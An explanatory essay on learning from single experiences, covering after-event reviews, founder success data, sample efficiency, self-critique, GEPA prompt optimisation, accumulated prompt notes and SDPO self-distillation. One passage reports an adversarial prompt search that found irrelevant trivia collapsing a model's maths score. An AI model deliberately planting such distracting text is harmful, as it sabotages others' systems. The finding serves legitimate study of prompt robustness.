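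For slower kinds of work, the evidence is thin and mixed. *A Quasi-Experimental Study of After-Event Reviews and Leadership Development* (2012) followed 173 people through four experiences over nine months and found that structured reviews helped them develop as leaders. A student thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, had groups in psychology courses hold reviews over a semester and found no overall improvement in performance. Participants in both studies had several experiences to learn from, whereas the founder of a failed company has one.

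### Learning from a single case

Organisations often have to learn from events too rare to average over, such as an accident or a failed product. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they can do this. They can study the event in more detail and from more points of view, or imagine near misses and other ways that history might have gone. The "or fewer" in the title refers to these imagined cases.

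The reply to Ord essentially proposes studying an event in more detail. But *Learning from samples of one or fewer* warns that none of these methods guarantees valid knowledge, or even agreement about what happened. More detail helps only where competing explanations predict different details, as with the discounted customers in the earlier example. Imagined histories depend on the same beliefs about cause and effect that the review is supposed to test.

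Hindsight bias makes it harder to learn from one failure. Once people know how something ended, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A founder whose company ran out of money will easily remember the worrying cash forecast from the first year, and may forget five other worries that came to nothing. The review then seems more conclusive than the evidence allows. A model that writes its diagnosis after seeing the result could make the same mistake. An exact transcript would not prevent this, because the model would still choose which facts to focus on.

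Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, say that organisations turn conclusions about their history into routines. They call it "superstitious learning" when a lesson feels compelling but the link it draws between action and result is wrong. Founders in the American computer industry could easily have made this mistake. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, found that 52% of computer start-ups founded in 1983 eventually went public, but only 18% of those founded in 1985. If two founders had run their companies identically, one starting in 1983 and the other in 1985, the first would have been much more likely to conclude that the approach worked.

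### Do founders who failed do better next time?

Gompers and colleagues tested this directly with data on 8,753 founders of 3,796 American companies backed by venture capital. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. They estimated how likely founders with different records were to succeed, adjusting for factors such as industry, year, location and the investors' experience.

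| Founder's record | Estimate by founder | Estimate by company | By company, same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30.3% | 30.7% | 28.9% |
| Failed before | 21.8% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| First company | 20.9% | 17.1% | 17.5% |

In the first column, founders who had failed did 0.9 percentage points better than beginners. The standard error is about 1.8 points, so the data are consistent with anything from nearly 3 points worse to a little over 4 points better. The second column treats each company as one case and asks whether anyone on the founding team had started a company before. Teams with experience but no earlier success did about 4 points better than teams with no experience, a statistically significant difference. In the third column, which compares companies backed by the same investor, the advantage shrinks to about 1 point and is not significant.

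Simply comparing repeat founders with beginners would have been misleading, because people who succeed are more likely to appear in the data again. Of the repeat founders, 36.7% had succeeded with their first company, compared with 24.3% of those who started only one. Before any adjustment, repeat founders succeeded with 29.1% of their later companies, against 25.3% for all first companies, but given who starts a second company, that gap is not necessarily evidence of learning.

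The advantage of earlier success may not come from learning either. The best predictor of success the second time was whether the founder had started the first company in a good industry and year. Those founders tended to choose well again, which Gompers and colleagues interpret as a skill. They also suggest that a good record attracts better staff, suppliers and customers, so success could help even a founder who had learned nothing from it.

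Selection could bias the comparison between founders who failed and beginners in either direction. Founders who failed are probably somewhat less able on average, because the beginners still include everyone who will go on to succeed. If the two groups perform equally well, the founders who failed may have learned enough to make up the difference. But investors decided which of them got another chance, and if investors chose the most impressive ones, the two groups could perform equally well without any learning.

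The categories are imperfect too. A founder whose earlier company never had venture capital counts as a beginner, which would hide some of the benefit of experience. A company that never went public counts as a failure even if someone bought it, although the results were similar when Gompers and colleagues counted acquisitions above $50 million as successes. Founders outside venture capital may learn differently. *A Market for Lemons* (2017) cites studies of more representative groups, which found cases of both success after failure and failure after success.

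The data give little support to the idea that reviewing one failed company makes the next one much more likely to succeed, although they can't rule out a useful gain. Patel's entrepreneur could still have learned an enormous amount. Over several years she has interviewed dozens of people, made hundreds of sales calls and dealt with the same suppliers every month. This work is repeated and brings fairly quick feedback, so it is much closer to what the debriefing studies examined than to a single failure. It may well make her better at running a company without much improving her chance of a stock market listing, which also depends on timing and competitors. The same is probably true of a model's month-long project, where the transcript contains many small episodes that are easier to learn from than the project as a whole.

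### The data that people and models need

Even when people learn a lot from one experience, a model may not learn as much from the same record. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, a generous count because it assumes about 15 hours a day. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as many. Patel puts the gap at close to a millionfold.

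The gap persists after pretraining, according to Patel. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO attempts it hundreds or thousands of times. Companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, but an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. This is suggestive, but it compares how companies choose to train models with how people study, and doesn't measure the minimum data a model needs.

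Patel rejects the objection that evolution did our pretraining for us, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes and a leading model's weights take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome is under 1 gigabyte, which helps Patel's case.) On this view, evolution supplied a good way of learning and good goals, and the brain learns most of its content within a lifetime. That seems plausible, but it also means that people start with an excellent learning method without needing any data to acquire it, and a model does not gain that method by reading the same review.

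Another objection is that the count leaves out sensory data. Patel estimates that including it raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and cuts the gap to roughly a thousandfold. He answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so these data can't be what makes people smart. But a blind person still hears, touches and moves around, and a deaf person still sees. The example shows that people can do without any one of these senses, but not that they could do without nearly all of them.

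Larger models also learn more from each token, and the brain has many more connections than current models have parameters. Patel uses the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study to estimate how far this could go. The law gives a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Suppose a developer has split a fixed amount of computing between N and D in the best way. Making N infinite would remove the middle term, and the model could then reach the same loss with fewer tokens:

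D′ = D × (1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, D′ is about 12% of D. This reduction of about 8.5 times, which Patel rounds to 10, is far too small to close even a thousandfold gap. The calculation applies only to models that learn as current ones do, so a different training method could do better.

Patel doesn't think the inefficiency makes training uneconomic. A developer pays once to teach a model a skill and can spread the cost over billions of sessions, which no employer can do with a person. This works for common tasks, but less well for a lesson that matters only to one company or project, because there are few later sessions to spread the cost over.

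O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts Patel's number but objects that it is "measuring the wrong loop", because the enormous amount of data goes into the training that produces the model. Once trained, a model can often learn from very little. For example, it can read the manual for an unfamiliar software library and use the library minutes later, without any change to its weights. This is arguably the fairer comparison with Patel's entrepreneur, who also had decades of learning behind her when she reviewed her company. But she keeps what she learned, whereas the model loses it when the text leaves its context window (the text it can consider at one time), unless something saves the lesson and shows it to the model again.

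## Written self-review without changing the model's weights

The simplest way to keep a lesson is to save it as text and show it to the model on later tasks. The weights stay the same, so this takes little compute and works at once. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recommends trying such methods before training for most tasks, mainly because they are cheaper and faster to revise. People can also read and correct a written lesson, which is much harder with a change spread across billions of weights.

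A saved lesson is only useful if the model diagnosed the problem correctly, and early results on whether models can do that were contradictory.

### Self-critique and reflection

Much of the confusion came from the word "self-correction", which covers both self-critique and reflection. They differ in whether the model sees new evidence before it revises. Suppose a model writes a program that converts dates. If it rereads the program and changes a line that looks wrong, that is self-critique. If someone runs the program first, it crashes on 29 February, and the model works out why, that is reflection. A checker that reports only "wrong" also provides new evidence. A second copy of the model rereading the program doesn't, because it has no information that the first copy lacked.

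In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. They reported that this raised the score from 44 to 67 on a task where the model has to write text containing a long list of given words.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model that fails a task reads the transcript and a signal that something went wrong, then writes a short diagnosis, which is included in its prompt when it tries the task again. The prompt usually holds no more than the last three diagnoses. Shinn and colleagues tested this on 134 household chores, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato, in a text-only simulation. A rule flagged an attempt as failing if the model kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. With written diagnoses, the model completed 130 of the chores over 12 trials,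 whereas without them it stopped improving after six or seven trials. The diagnoses also eliminated almost all cases of a common mistake, in which the model acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up.

The written diagnosis itself seemed to help. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a model that saw its last transcript and a diagnosis answered eight more questions correctly than one that saw only the transcript. The size of the effect is uncertain because the difference is only a few questions.

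Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that several of these experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. They repeated this set-up with GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, and accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But the model had up to two more tries whenever it was wrong, and picking at random among the untried options would have fixed half of its mistakes, raising accuracy to 87.9%.

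When Huang and colleagues withheld the correct answers, accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds of revision. Asking for a review seems to have pushed the model towards switching answers, and the wrong options often looked plausible. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed the result, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on the same kind of problem. GPT-4-Turbo, the newest model in the study, lost only 1 to 1.5 points with the default review prompt, or two or three questions out of 200, so its result is better read as no gain than as harm.

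They also retested Self-Refine and found that its instructions for revising explained the task better than its instructions for the first answer. With a clearer first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered this to 75.1. Several copies of a model debating mathematics problems reached 83.0% using nine responses per problem, whereas a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Self-critique therefore has to do better than using the same amount of computing for more attempts, which is a harder test than beating a single answer.

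### What newer models can correct

Later benchmarks mostly support the view that outside evidence matters, although unaided revision sometimes helps. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods across a range of models. Reflexion without external tools lowered the average score on school mathematics problems from 86.5% to 67.6%, while a version with tools raised it to 89.9%. Self-Refine added 6.7 points on harder mathematics and 22 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The GPQA gain looks suspicious because the models started at 18.6%, and guessing among the usual four options should score about 25%. The starting prompt probably lowered their scores, much as it had in the original Self-Refine experiment. For models already trained to reason at length, extra correction added little and took more time.

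*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated a model's ability to find faults in its answers from its ability to fix them. The researchers gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, with a checklist of about ten requirements for each answer. Most models barely improved when they revised their answers over five turns without feedback. GPT-5 scored 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.3%, and the proprietary reasoning models' scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. When the researchers listed the unmet requirements after each turn, Claude Opus 4.1 rose by almost 80 points to 98.4%, and most large models passed 90%.

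The difference somewhat exaggerates the value of feedback. Lee and colleagues built most of the checklists from reference answers, so telling a model which requirement it missed may reveal part of the solution. Still, the models could clearly fix faults they had failed to find.

Those models are more than a year old, and a newer study shows that the best current ones can act on precise feedback almost perfectly, at least on small tasks. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write short texts under strict rules, such as an exact word count with certain phrases included. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0%, while the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded 17.4% of the time. Size did not explain everything, since Llama 3.1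 8B reached 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. Failing models often repeated an earlier draft word for word. The trouble models had using good feedback in *Feedback Friction* therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, and may be largely gone in the best models for simple corrections.

Research mathematics offers the best case for review without new evidence, because a written proof contains nearly everything needed to check it. But a model tends to accept its own proof as correct. Liu describes Rethlas, a system in which a copy of the model with a fresh context referees the proof. The copy that writes the proof keeps its full history of ideas and dead ends, while the referee sees only the finished proof and its references, and returns a list of errors and gaps. They repeat this until the referee finds none. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong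 proof, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes, with one faulty citation. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a similar pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved alone.

These comparisons don't isolate the referee's effect, because Rethlas also searches 8.5 million published statements and may run for hours, and Liu presents selected successes. But how the review is organised seems to matter. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory manuscript over 12 rounds, while a system built on the older GPT-5.6 Sol found one. In that system, one copy of the model proposes errors and another tries to confirm them.

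### GEPA: turning attempts into a better prompt

Fixing one answer does nothing for the next task. As Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *SELF*, point out, a model that only revises its answers can repeat the same error indefinitely, because its weights have not changed. Reflexion stores its diagnoses, but in the experiments above the model used them to retry the task they came from. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, looks for lessons that help across a whole family of tasks and writes them into the prompt. It works as follows:

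1. **Run the system.** The software takes one prompt from a pool and runs the model with it on a few training tasks.
2. **Collect the traces.** It records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It also keeps any text that the scoring program produces on the way to a score, such as a compiler error or a list of failed requirements.
3. **Write a diagnosis and change the prompt.** A model reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new version.
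4. **Test it.** The software runs the new prompt on the same few tasks and discards it unless the score improves.
5. **Score the survivors** on a separate validation set and add them to the pool.
6. **Choose the next prompt to improve.** The candidates are prompts that hold the best score on at least one validation task, after the software removes any that another prompt beats or equals everywhere. A prompt that leads on more tasks is more likely to be picked.

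When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the best average. Step 6 keeps the search from getting stuck on that prompt. Another prompt may be the only one that solves a certain kind of problem, so its instructions could be worth developing even if its average is lower. Across four task families, keeping a varied set of prompts gained 12 points on average, compared with 6 for always improving the top prompt.

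Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The tasks were answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), checking claims against documents (HoVer), following precise instructions (IFBench), getting help from an outside model without leaking private details (PUPA), and two sets of mathematics problems. GRPO training used 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Before, % | GRPO, % | GEPA, % | GEPA's attempts |
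|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six benchmarks, by 0.7 to 19 points, and lost by 6 points on AIME. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. The average saving in total attempts is about sixfold. GEPA used most of its attempts to score prompts on the validation set and drew its lessons from very few training attempts, which Agrawal and colleagues count at between 79 and 737 to reach the best prompt.

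This is good evidence that a model can learn a lot from a small number of transcripts. It is weaker evidence against GRPO, which gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. GRPO may have been a poor fit for these systems, given how little it achieved in 24,000 attempts, although Agrawal and colleagues got a similar result when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. GEPA also read the scoring program's text, while GRPO received only the score, so the comparison includes the benefit of better information as well as that of reflecting on it.

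### Lessons that carry over

One of GEPA's HotpotQA prompts shows the difference between a useful lesson and one that is too specific. The system first searches for the original question and summarises what it finds, and the model then writes a query for a second search. The starting prompt contained little more than an instruction to write this query from the question and the summary.

The optimised prompt tells the model to work out what is still missing and search for that, without rephrasing the question. In its example, the question is about a whole region and the first search returned the population of one small parish, so the second query should be something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

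Suppose the next question asks about an album, and the first search returns a page about one of its songs. Following the general lesson, the model would look for the album. The lesson "search for the population of the Madeira archipelago" would have fixed the earlier failure just as well, but it wouldn't help here. This is why GEPA needs the validation set in step 5. A lesson about Madeira could pass step 4, which reuses the tasks that the lesson came from, but it is unlikely to improve scores on other tasks.

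How much does the diagnosis contribute, compared with simply trying many prompts and keeping the best? Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, tested this with a search method similar to GEPA's. They varied what the model sees when it rewrites the prompt, using Qwen3.5-9B on five sets of tasks. These are the average gains on held-out problems for five of their nine strategies:

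| What the model sees when rewriting | How the software picks a new prompt | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | Tests on examples | 8.0 |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | Tests on examples | 7.5 |
| No examples | Tests on examples | 4.5 |
| A random sample of attempts | Tests on examples | 3.6 |
| No examples | No preliminary test | 1.4 |

Showing only failures gave the best overall result, but almost all of its lead comes from one set of mathematics problems, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Across the other four sets, showing only failures gained about 1.5 points, while writing prompts without seeing any examples gained about 2.5, provided that the software tested the prompts before accepting them. Much of what looks like learning from mistakes may therefore be trial and error, with tests to reject bad prompts. Zhou and Cheng ran each combination only once,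 so the exact ranking is unreliable.

The filter can also mislead. On IFBench, scores rose by an average of 10.7 points on the examples used to choose prompts but only 2.9 on held-out ones. On GPQA, they rose by 4.9 on the examples used to choose prompts but fell by 1.7 on held-out ones. When the validation sample is small, a prompt can fit it by luck. Choosing prompts by a model's opinion instead of by testing them did worse on average.

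Their results also complicate the advice to write general lessons. Asking the model to record facts and formulas from the examples, rather than forbidding it to, raised scores by 6.2 points on HotpotQA but lowered them by 2.2 points on olympiad mathematics.

### Accumulating lessons over many tasks

A model that works on thousands of problems could build up a large stock of lessons. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes E-SPL, a system that does this alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. In each round, the model attempts problems under several competing system prompts (standing instructions that it reads before every task), and the software ranks the prompts by how often they lead to success. A fixed copy of the original model then reviews the attempts made under the top-ranked prompt, writes down lessons and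 edits them into a new version of that prompt. Reinforcement learning also uses the same attempts to update the model's weights.

The prompts come to resemble a mathematician's notebook. One lesson recommends a technique called Möbius inversion for sums over pairs of numbers with no common factor. Zhang and colleagues show the model citing this lesson on a later problem, which asks how many ways two numbers that share no factor with 143 can add up to a third such number below 143. The model applied the relevant lesson and reached the correct answer, 5,940, but it may not have needed the lesson, because a symmetry argument gives the answer in a couple of lines.

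Some lessons are false, such as one that gives a formula for the largest number that divides (n − a₁)(n − a₂)… for every whole number n. For each prime p, the formula groups the aᵢ by their remainder after division by p and uses the size of the smallest group as the power of p. For four consecutive numbers, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), it gives 2² × 3 = 12, because two of the numbers are always even and at least one is divisible by 3. But one of the two even numbers is also divisible by 4, so the true answer is 24. The formula can still help because it gives a correct lower bound, so outcome rewards would not necessarily remove it. An advantage of keeping the lesson in the prompt rather than the weights is that someone who reads it can fix the mistake.

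A growing collection of notes also has drawbacks, because irrelevant text can be surprisingly harmful. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for prompts that lower performance, they found one containing trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began printing the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

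Mathematics systems deal with this by controlling what goes into the store and what each model reads. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, keeps plans and dead ends separate from facts that a referee has accepted. A worker loads only the facts it needs, and withdrawing a false fact removes everything that depended on it. Liu reports that Danus collected 3,157 accepted facts in one five-day run, and that the final theorem depended on 499 of them. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes another system, Ansatz, that reuses experience across problems. In both systems, though, the referee is a language model, and if it misses an error, the other models treat that error as a fact.

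### Can notes carry a skill?

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that some of what people learn cannot be written down. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In Patel's hypothetical alternative, each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however much the teacher improves the notes. Patel says that people who use language models are in the teacher's position because they can change only the instructions.

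Patel had a milder problem with Claude Code, a programming tool that compresses long sessions into summaries. Afterwards it would often undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Better notes would solve this, since the reason would have fitted in a sentence, but the saxophone student needs something that can't be put into words.

*Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, a blog post, replies that people who find models hard to teach are not using them well, and that the hundred hours Patel spent building tools were too few to judge. Some users may be using models badly, but that doesn't show that notes can teach a model a skill.

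A better reply is that a model reading the notes has already learned a great deal of mathematics, programming and writing, and may only need to know which of its abilities to use. Similarly, instructions that are useless to a child might be quite useful to a professional clarinettist picking up a saxophone.

GEPA includes a test close to Patel's experiment. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini prompts that had been developed on a different model, Qwen3 8B. GPT-4.1 Mini had made none of the attempts behind those prompts, but its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on its own attempts. Scores rose by nearly 28 points on HotpotQA and 11 on the privacy task, but only by about 3 and 1 on the two mathematics sets. The prompts seem to have passed on a good search procedure but little ability to solve competition problems.

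The two positions predict different results when the same model learns the same tasks from notes and from training. If notes cannot convey the skill, scores from notes should rise at first and then level off below those from training. If the model mostly needs good instructions, the two methods should end with similar scores. Zhang and colleagues compared them by running E-SPL with the model's weights frozen (notes alone), with the prompt fixed (training alone), and with both free to change. On tasks where gpt-oss-120b had to search for information, notes alone reached 34.0%, training alone 44.2% and the combination 48.6%. This supports Patel, although with 64 test questions the 10-point gap is only six or seven questions. In mathematics, with the much larger DeepSeek-v3.1, notes alone beat training on two of three tests and scored slightly lower on the third. Notes alone also improved quickly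 at first and then levelled off.

The GEPA results don't support a general rule that notes suffice for mathematics and practice is necessary for search, since training won on AIME and notes won easily on HotpotQA. The mathematics results may differ because DeepSeek-v3.1 probably had more unused ability for instructions to bring out than an 8-billion-parameter model did. The search results may differ because GEPA improved a system with a fixed sequence of searches, whereas the model in E-SPL decided when to search and what to do with the results. Making many small decisions well may take more practice than following a two-step procedure. Both explanations are guesses, since the experiments also used different feedback and different amounts of training.

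The combination did best in all four of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. It also beat GRPO on the two mathematics tests where they matched the amount of computation, so extra attempts alone do not seem to explain the advantage there. That suggests training taught the models something their notes had missed, even in mathematics, where the notes worked well. However, all of these tasks have short, checkable answers. Patel's editors became good over months by noticing what an audience liked, and nobody in these experiments tried to put that kind of knowledge into a prompt.

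## Training a model on its own judgement after feedback

Self-distillation trains a lesson into the model's weights instead of keeping it in the prompt. The model learns to make the same predictions without a message such as "Don't include n" as it makes with that message in the prompt. This adapts an older method in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

### Learning from a stronger model

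In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the predictions of a "teacher" model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced this method in 2015 using soft labels, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains. A soft label replaces the single correct token at each position with the teacher's whole probability distribution, so the student also learns which other continuations would have been reasonable.

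In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice rarely reaches. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no practice in what to do next, and the errors compound. The standard name for this problem is exposure bias (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

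In on-policy distillation, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) developed for language models, the student writes the attempt. At each position, the teacher computes the probability of each possible next token given what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the chess comparison, a coach now grades every move of the novice's own games.

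Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a small student model answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan and a much larger teacher model grades its attempt. The correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the question correctly, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the student's wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the preceding text. This is sensible credit assignment, since the mistake came earlier, but it also shows that the credit measures how far the teacher would have departed from the student at each token, not whether the token is right.

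On-policy distillation can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, in which reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to bring a small model to 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 update steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less compute.

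That saving doesn't include the compute used to produce the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab interprets reinforcement learning as using most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and distillation as a shortcut for teaching that strategy once it has been found. If a laboratory wants its best model to do something that no existing model can do, there is no stronger teacher to copy.

### Replacing the stronger model with a better-informed one

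A teacher only has to make better predictions than the student. *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) lists two ways to achieve this. The teacher can be a stronger model with different weights, or it can have the same weights as the student but more information in its context. The rest of the algorithm is identical in both cases.

Hübotter and colleagues built their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), on the second option. One round works like this:

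1. **Attempt.** The model answers the same question several times, usually eight.
2. **Feedback.** The environment checks each attempt and returns whatever text it produces, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. **A second prompt.** The software writes a longer prompt with the question, a successful attempt from the same group if there was one, the feedback, and an instruction to solve the question correctly. The model with this prompt is the self-teacher.
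4. **Re-scoring.** The self-teacher does not write a new answer. The software places the original attempt after the longer prompt and computes the probabilities the model now gives to each of its tokens, and to the likeliest alternatives.
5. **Update.** Training moves the model's probabilities under the ordinary prompt towards those of the self-teacher.

Re-scoring adds little time, because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time.

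Write x for the question, f for the extra information, and hₜ for the part of the answer before position t. The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, hₜ) ‖ π(· | x, f, hₜ) )

Here π is the model's distribution over the next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q match. Training holds the self-teacher's distribution fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

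Minimising this loss amounts to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for every candidate token v at every position:

Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, hₜ) / π(v | x, hₜ) ]

Take the program that should have left out n. The model wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the shorter `range(1, n)` would have been right. The interesting position is just after the "n". Suppose the probabilities there were as follows (the numbers are invented):

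| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.8 | 0.2 | ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39 |
| ) | 0.1 | 0.7 | ln 7 ≈ +1.95 |
| anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | ln 1 = 0 |

The plus sign gets a large negative credit, and the closing bracket, which the model never wrote, gets a large positive one. The feedback doesn't change the model's prediction at the word "return", a few tokens earlier, so the credit there is 0.

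If two of eight attempts had succeeded, GRPO would have given every token of this failed attempt, including "return", the same advantage of about −0.58. It would not have assigned an advantage to the bracket, because it assigns them only to tokens the model wrote. If all eight had failed, every GRPO advantage would have been 0, but SDPO would still have penalised the plus sign.

In the coding experiments, SDPO tracked the 20 most likely tokens at each position plus one value for all the rest, so a 1,000-token answer received 21,000 separate credits. The software computes all of these credits from the model, the attempt and the feedback, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the environment than those three inputs do. SDPO adds a way to use the feedback and apply it at particular tokens.

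The self-teacher shares its weights with the student, so any error the student picks up can reappear in its next target and may destabilize training. When Hübotter and colleagues let the self-teacher change as fast as the student, accuracy on the coding problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. With the self-teacher frozen at its starting weights, accuracy reached 48.8%. Two versions in which the self-teacher followed the student slowly reached 49.3% and 50.6%. The student ended up more accurate than the original self-teacher had been, even though the self-teacher had access to the feedback.

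### SDPO on programming problems

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, and the 131 competition problems in LiveCodeBench v6. The model scored 27.9% before training. GRPO, with several recent improvements, raised this to 41.2%, and SDPO raised it to 48.8%. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final score. Three other variants of outcome-reward training scored between 37.8% and 41.2%, so the GRPO baseline does not look unusually weak.

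However, the model trained on the same 131 problems that it was later tested on, and the test cases used in training were a random half of those that decided the final score. The 48.8% therefore measures how well a model solves problems it has practised. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, because both methods had the same practice. The paper also reports that SDPO beat Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but this comparison means little. Later work has tested whether the gains carry over to new problems.

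Hübotter and colleagues varied what the self-teacher could read, and measured accuracy up to step 60 of training:

| What the self-teacher reads | Its own accuracy before training, % | Student after training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Environment output only | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt by the model | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Error messages and failed tests alone brought the student to about GRPO's level, though GRPO's 41.2% comes from a slightly longer run. This feedback helped most alongside a working solution, where it added almost 6 points. Oddly, it did so while barely improving the self-teacher's own answers (42.4% to 42.5%). Perhaps a message about a particular bug mainly helps the self-teacher find the fault in the existing attempt, which is what re-scoring requires. Including the original attempt in the longer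 prompt made things worse, because the self-teacher then tended to stick to it.

Another test separated the effect of using more information from the effect of assigning credit precisely. The researchers averaged SDPO's credits over each attempt into a single number, so that every token in the attempt got the same credit, as in GRPO. This still beat GRPO. Assigning credit to one likely token at each position did better, and assigning it to many alternatives did best. So part of the gain comes from using more information, and part from applying it to the right tokens.

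Training on the student's own attempts also helped. When the model instead trained on successful new answers written by the self-teacher, accuracy reached only 42.7%, even though this took twice as much generation.

SDPO's advantage depends on how well the model can already interpret feedback. In the Qwen3 family, the gain over GRPO was slight for the smallest models and grew with size. In the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Hübotter and colleagues expect larger gains from models stronger than Qwen3-8B, but their experiments stop at that size.

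### Science questions without any text feedback

SDPO can also run where the environment returns only a score. The self-teacher then reads one of the model's own successful attempts and uses it to re-score the failures. (If the whole group fails, the self-teacher has nothing useful to read, and SDPO is stuck in much the same way as GRPO.) Hübotter and colleagues tried this on undergraduate science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request, and kept separate questions for testing. Overall, SDPO scored 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. These are the best scores within five hours of training:

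| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
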